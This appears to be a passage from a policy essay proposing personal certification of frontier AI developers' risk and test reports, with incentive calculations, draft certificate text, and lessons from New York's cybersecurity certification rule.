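To work out the signer's incentives with invented figures, suppose that 5 percent of draft reports are false and that half of all false reports come to light after publication. The sanction is $4 million. Checking a report costs the signer $40,000, counting her time and the trouble it causes her inside the company, and catches a false report 80 percent of the time. If she finds a falsehood, she refuses to sign and loses $1 million in pay and prospects.

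If the law punishes signers who fail to inquire, signing without looking has an expected cost of:

*0.05 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100,000*

If she looks first, she pays for the check, and on the 4 percent of occasions when she finds a falsehood she also pays for refusing:

*$40,000 + (0.05 × 0.8 × $1 million) = $80,000*

She owes nothing for a falsehood that her check missed, because she made a reasonable inquiry. Strict liability removes that protection, which adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $20,000, to the cost of checking.

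| Rule | Signing without looking | Looking first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law punishes only knowledge | $0 | $80,000 | Not looking |
| The law punishes failure to inquire | $100,000 | $80,000 | Looking |
| The same, but refusing costs $2 million | $100,000 | $120,000 | Not looking |
| Strict liability, refusing costs $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | Neither |

When the signer checks the report, the chance that it is false when published falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. A knowledge standard gives her a reason not to check, unless a court would treat her avoidance as wilful blindness. Strict liability gives her less reason to check than a duty to inquire does, because she is still liable for whatever a careful check misses. The figures therefore support punishing her for failing to inquire and leaving strict liability to the company.

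The cost of refusing to sign matters as much as the size of the sanction. Under the duty to inquire, inquiring is cheaper for the signer only while refusal costs her less than $1.5 million. If refusal costs $1 million, the sanction must exceed $3.2 million for inquiry to be cheaper. A legislature could raise the sanction or make refusal safer, and the second option doesn't deter good candidates from taking the job.

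The duty works less well at careful companies. If only 2 percent of draft reports are false, signing without checking has an expected cost of $40,000 and checking costs $56,000, so the signer stops checking. A regulator could correct this by inspecting one certificate in five and fining the signer $250,000 if she has no record of the checks, whether or not the report is false. That adds $50,000 to the expected cost of signing without checking.

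All this assumes that she cares only about money, treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to its average cost, and pays the sanction herself. If her employer or an insurer pays, she loses most of her reason to look. In one New York cybersecurity settlement, described by the law firm Pillsbury, the companies had to agree not to recover their $2.25 million penalty from insurers or anyone else. A certification law would need a similar rule for individuals.

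The calculation also assumes that the regulator can tell what the signer did. A signer who found a falsehood could sign anyway and claim that her check had missed it. If the regulator could disprove that claim in fewer than half of the cases where the falsehood was exposed, she would be better off lying than refusing to sign.

The sums leave out prison, reputation and conscience, which might all make her more careful. They also leave out false alarms and the harm a false report does to the public. They assume the 5 percent is fixed, although staff may write more carefully if they expect her to check. Most importantly, a head of testing who finds an error would usually get it corrected. If arguing for a correction cost her $50,000 instead of the $1 million for refusing, looking would cost only $42,000 in total.

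### Making refusal ordinary

New York changed its cybersecurity rule so that companies that cannot truthfully certify compliance can report noncompliance instead. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that under the earlier version a company could not certify compliance for a year in which it had found any lapse, however minor or quickly fixed. A company can now certify "material" compliance. Otherwise, it files an acknowledgment of noncompliance that lists the parts of the rule it has not met, describes the extent of the noncompliance, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are complete. The same two people sign either document.

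An AI law could copy this. A head of testing who could not sign would write a refusal notice stating which sentences she could not certify and why. The developer would have to send the notice to the regulator unedited within four business days. A deputy could still sign, but only with the notice attached. If the head of testing lost her job within a year, the developer would have to explain why, and she could speak to the regulator privately.

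The law must also settle what happens to the model. An indefinite ban on release would give her great power and her employer a strong reason to replace her with someone more compliant. A fixed wait, perhaps ten working days while the regulator reads the notice, would cost the company less and so put less pressure on her. Models already in use would stay in use unless the regulator ordered otherwise.

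### The text

With those choices made, the certificate could read:

> **Certificate for the risk report on [models], [quarter]**
>
> *Head of testing:* I have read this report. After reasonable inquiry, I believe it describes every planned test and its result accurately, except as stated in Annex C.
>
> Annex A lists which tests AI systems ran, graded or summarised, how many results my staff checked independently, how they chose those results, and every error they found.
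>
> Annex B lists the limits of these tests, including any sign that a model recognised a test.
>
> I do not certify that any model is safe. If I learn that this certificate is wrong or out of date, I will tell the regulator within four business days.
>
> *Chief executive:* I gave the head of testing the time, staff and records she requested. Neither I nor, to my knowledge, anyone else pressed her to sign. Annex C includes, unedited, every objection and refusal by anyone asked to sign this certificate or a supporting statement.

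The certificate uses "After reasonable inquiry, I believe" instead of "to my knowledge" because an officer could truthfully sign the latter without reading anything. "Every planned test" rules out a summary that omits a test without saying so, provided that someone fixed the list of tests beforehand. "Independently" means that the checkers graded the answers before seeing the AI's grades, and the regulations should define it that way.

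The last sentence of the chief executive's certificate is not limited to what he knows, because he controls how objections reach him. He can tell staff to send them all to one address and have someone outside the testing team collect them.

The officer whose staff regraded 300 answers and missed four dangerous ones could sign this certificate honestly, and Annex A would show how small her sample was. The officer who forgot to open the log could not truthfully claim to have made a reasonable inquiry.

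### The supporting statements

The head of testing also depends on other people. An early version of New York's cybersecurity certificate, the NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance*, required signers to confirm that they had reviewed documents, certifications and opinions from staff, outside vendors and others "as necessary", but left them to decide what was necessary. A certificate for AI tests can instead list the required sub-certifications, in which each person attests to facts they know directly.

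| Who signs | What they state |
|---|---|
| Engineer in charge of each group of tests | "I set up these tests on model version [number], using the list dated [date]. I have reported every result, including runs that failed or stopped early." |
| Leader of the checking team | "My team graded [number] answers in each category before seeing the AI's grades. Annex A reports every disagreement." |
| Editor of the report | "I compared every figure with the original record. AI drafted these sections: [list]." |

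Each form would end with the same open question: "What do you know that might change a reader's view of this report?" The signer would have to write an answer, even if it was "nothing". The president of the machinery group's subsidiary could truthfully certify that he knew of no breach of policy, but with this question on the form, he would have had to mention the customer's favour or lie about it.

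The engineer who set up the AI agent signs for the tests it ran. The agent can produce a complete log of 4,000 tests, but it does not sign because nobody can fine it or make it answer to a court. The engineer's statement covers how she set up the agent and what she reported, because she did not watch every run.

### Three objections

Few people have the expertise to do this checking. ARI's blueprint states that no healthy market for independent verifiers exists today, and Brundage and colleagues list expanding audit firms quickly without losing quality among their most urgent challenges. A developer's own checkers come from much the same pool. Regrading 3,000 answers at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, and that person needs to know biology if the answers are in the biological weapons category. The largest developers can staff this every quarter,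 but a smaller company might struggle, so the duty should apply only to the few developers with the most capable models.

The certificate also needs a willing signer. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* observes that most compliance and risk leaders never applied to be the named owner of AI accountability, but a growing number are becoming one. Someone given the duty this way may lack both the knowledge and the authority it requires. The law should therefore let the regulator reject an unqualified signer, as the FAA can reject a unit member.

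The second objection is that certificates create too much paperwork. British firms complained that annual certificates for their staff added little, and Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". This draft requires a certificate every quarter and before each major release, along with many supporting statements. Some of this paperwork is hard to avoid, because the supporting statements record who knew what. The regulator could cut the rest by exempting small updates and letting developers carry forward unchanged annexes.

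Legal caution is harder to deal with. A lawyer reviewing the report for a strictly liable company may cut a worrying but uncertain result, or fill Annex B with warnings too general to be useful, such as "tests may not reflect all real-world behaviour".

ARI proposes to protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and never to penalize a truthful disclosure by itself. The certificate should come with both protections, for the signer as well as her employer. Even so, a victim's lawyer could use a frank Annex B as evidence that the company knew about a danger. The regulator could receive the full annex in confidence and publish a summary, as ARI proposes for some filings, but outsiders would then have less to check. The regulator would also have to specify what Annex B must cover. It is unknown how much signing would reduce candour, because no frontier developer has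 yet had to sign such a certificate.

### Signs that the certificate has become a formality

New York's cybersecurity rule has been in force since 2017, and some companies have wrongly certified that they complied with it. One company filed improper certificates for four years, from 2018 to 2021, and paid a $2 million penalty, according to Pillsbury. The regulator also found that the company's email system lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* describes a mortgage lender that blocked an intruder from an employee's email, investigated no further, and then certified that it had complied with the rules all year.

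Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, certified full compliance although they had not implemented multi-factor authentication as the rule required. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities* suggests that the regulator might have tolerated the technical delay but not a false certificate. These cases came to light because something went wrong or an investigator looked. A regulator can watch for several patterns to catch false certificates sooner.

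The simplest warning sign is a certificate that never changes. A developer's models and tests change every few months, so if Annex B has the same wording for four quarters, someone is probably copying it. Signing times can also show that a review was rushed. If the last supporting statement arrived at 4 p.m. and the head of testing signed at 4:10, she can't have read that statement very carefully.

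Checkers who never find anything are another warning sign. If the AI grader makes one error in 1,000 and staff check 3,000 answers a quarter, they should find about three errors. They will find none in about one quarter out of 20, but four such quarters in a row would happen by chance only about six times in a million. Either the grader is much better than anyone thought or the staff have stopped looking. Planting a few known errors would show which.

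Refusals at a single company are too rare to tell whether its signer is diligent. On the figures used earlier, a diligent signer would find a falsehood in 4 percent of reports, or about once in six years. Across ten developers that together file 40 reports a year, the regulator should expect one or two such discoveries a year. If the signers were diligent, the chance of three years without any would be less than 1 percent. The regulator should count corrections and exceptions as well as refusals, since most discoveries will lead to a corrected report.

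The regulator should also watch who signs. If the job of signing passes from the head of testing to a compliance manager, and then to the manager's deputy, the company has probably decided that the signature matters more than the checking. The regulator can encourage the same attitude by filing certificates unread, because a head of testing who has signed eight without being asked about an annex has little reason to expect anyone to read the ninth.
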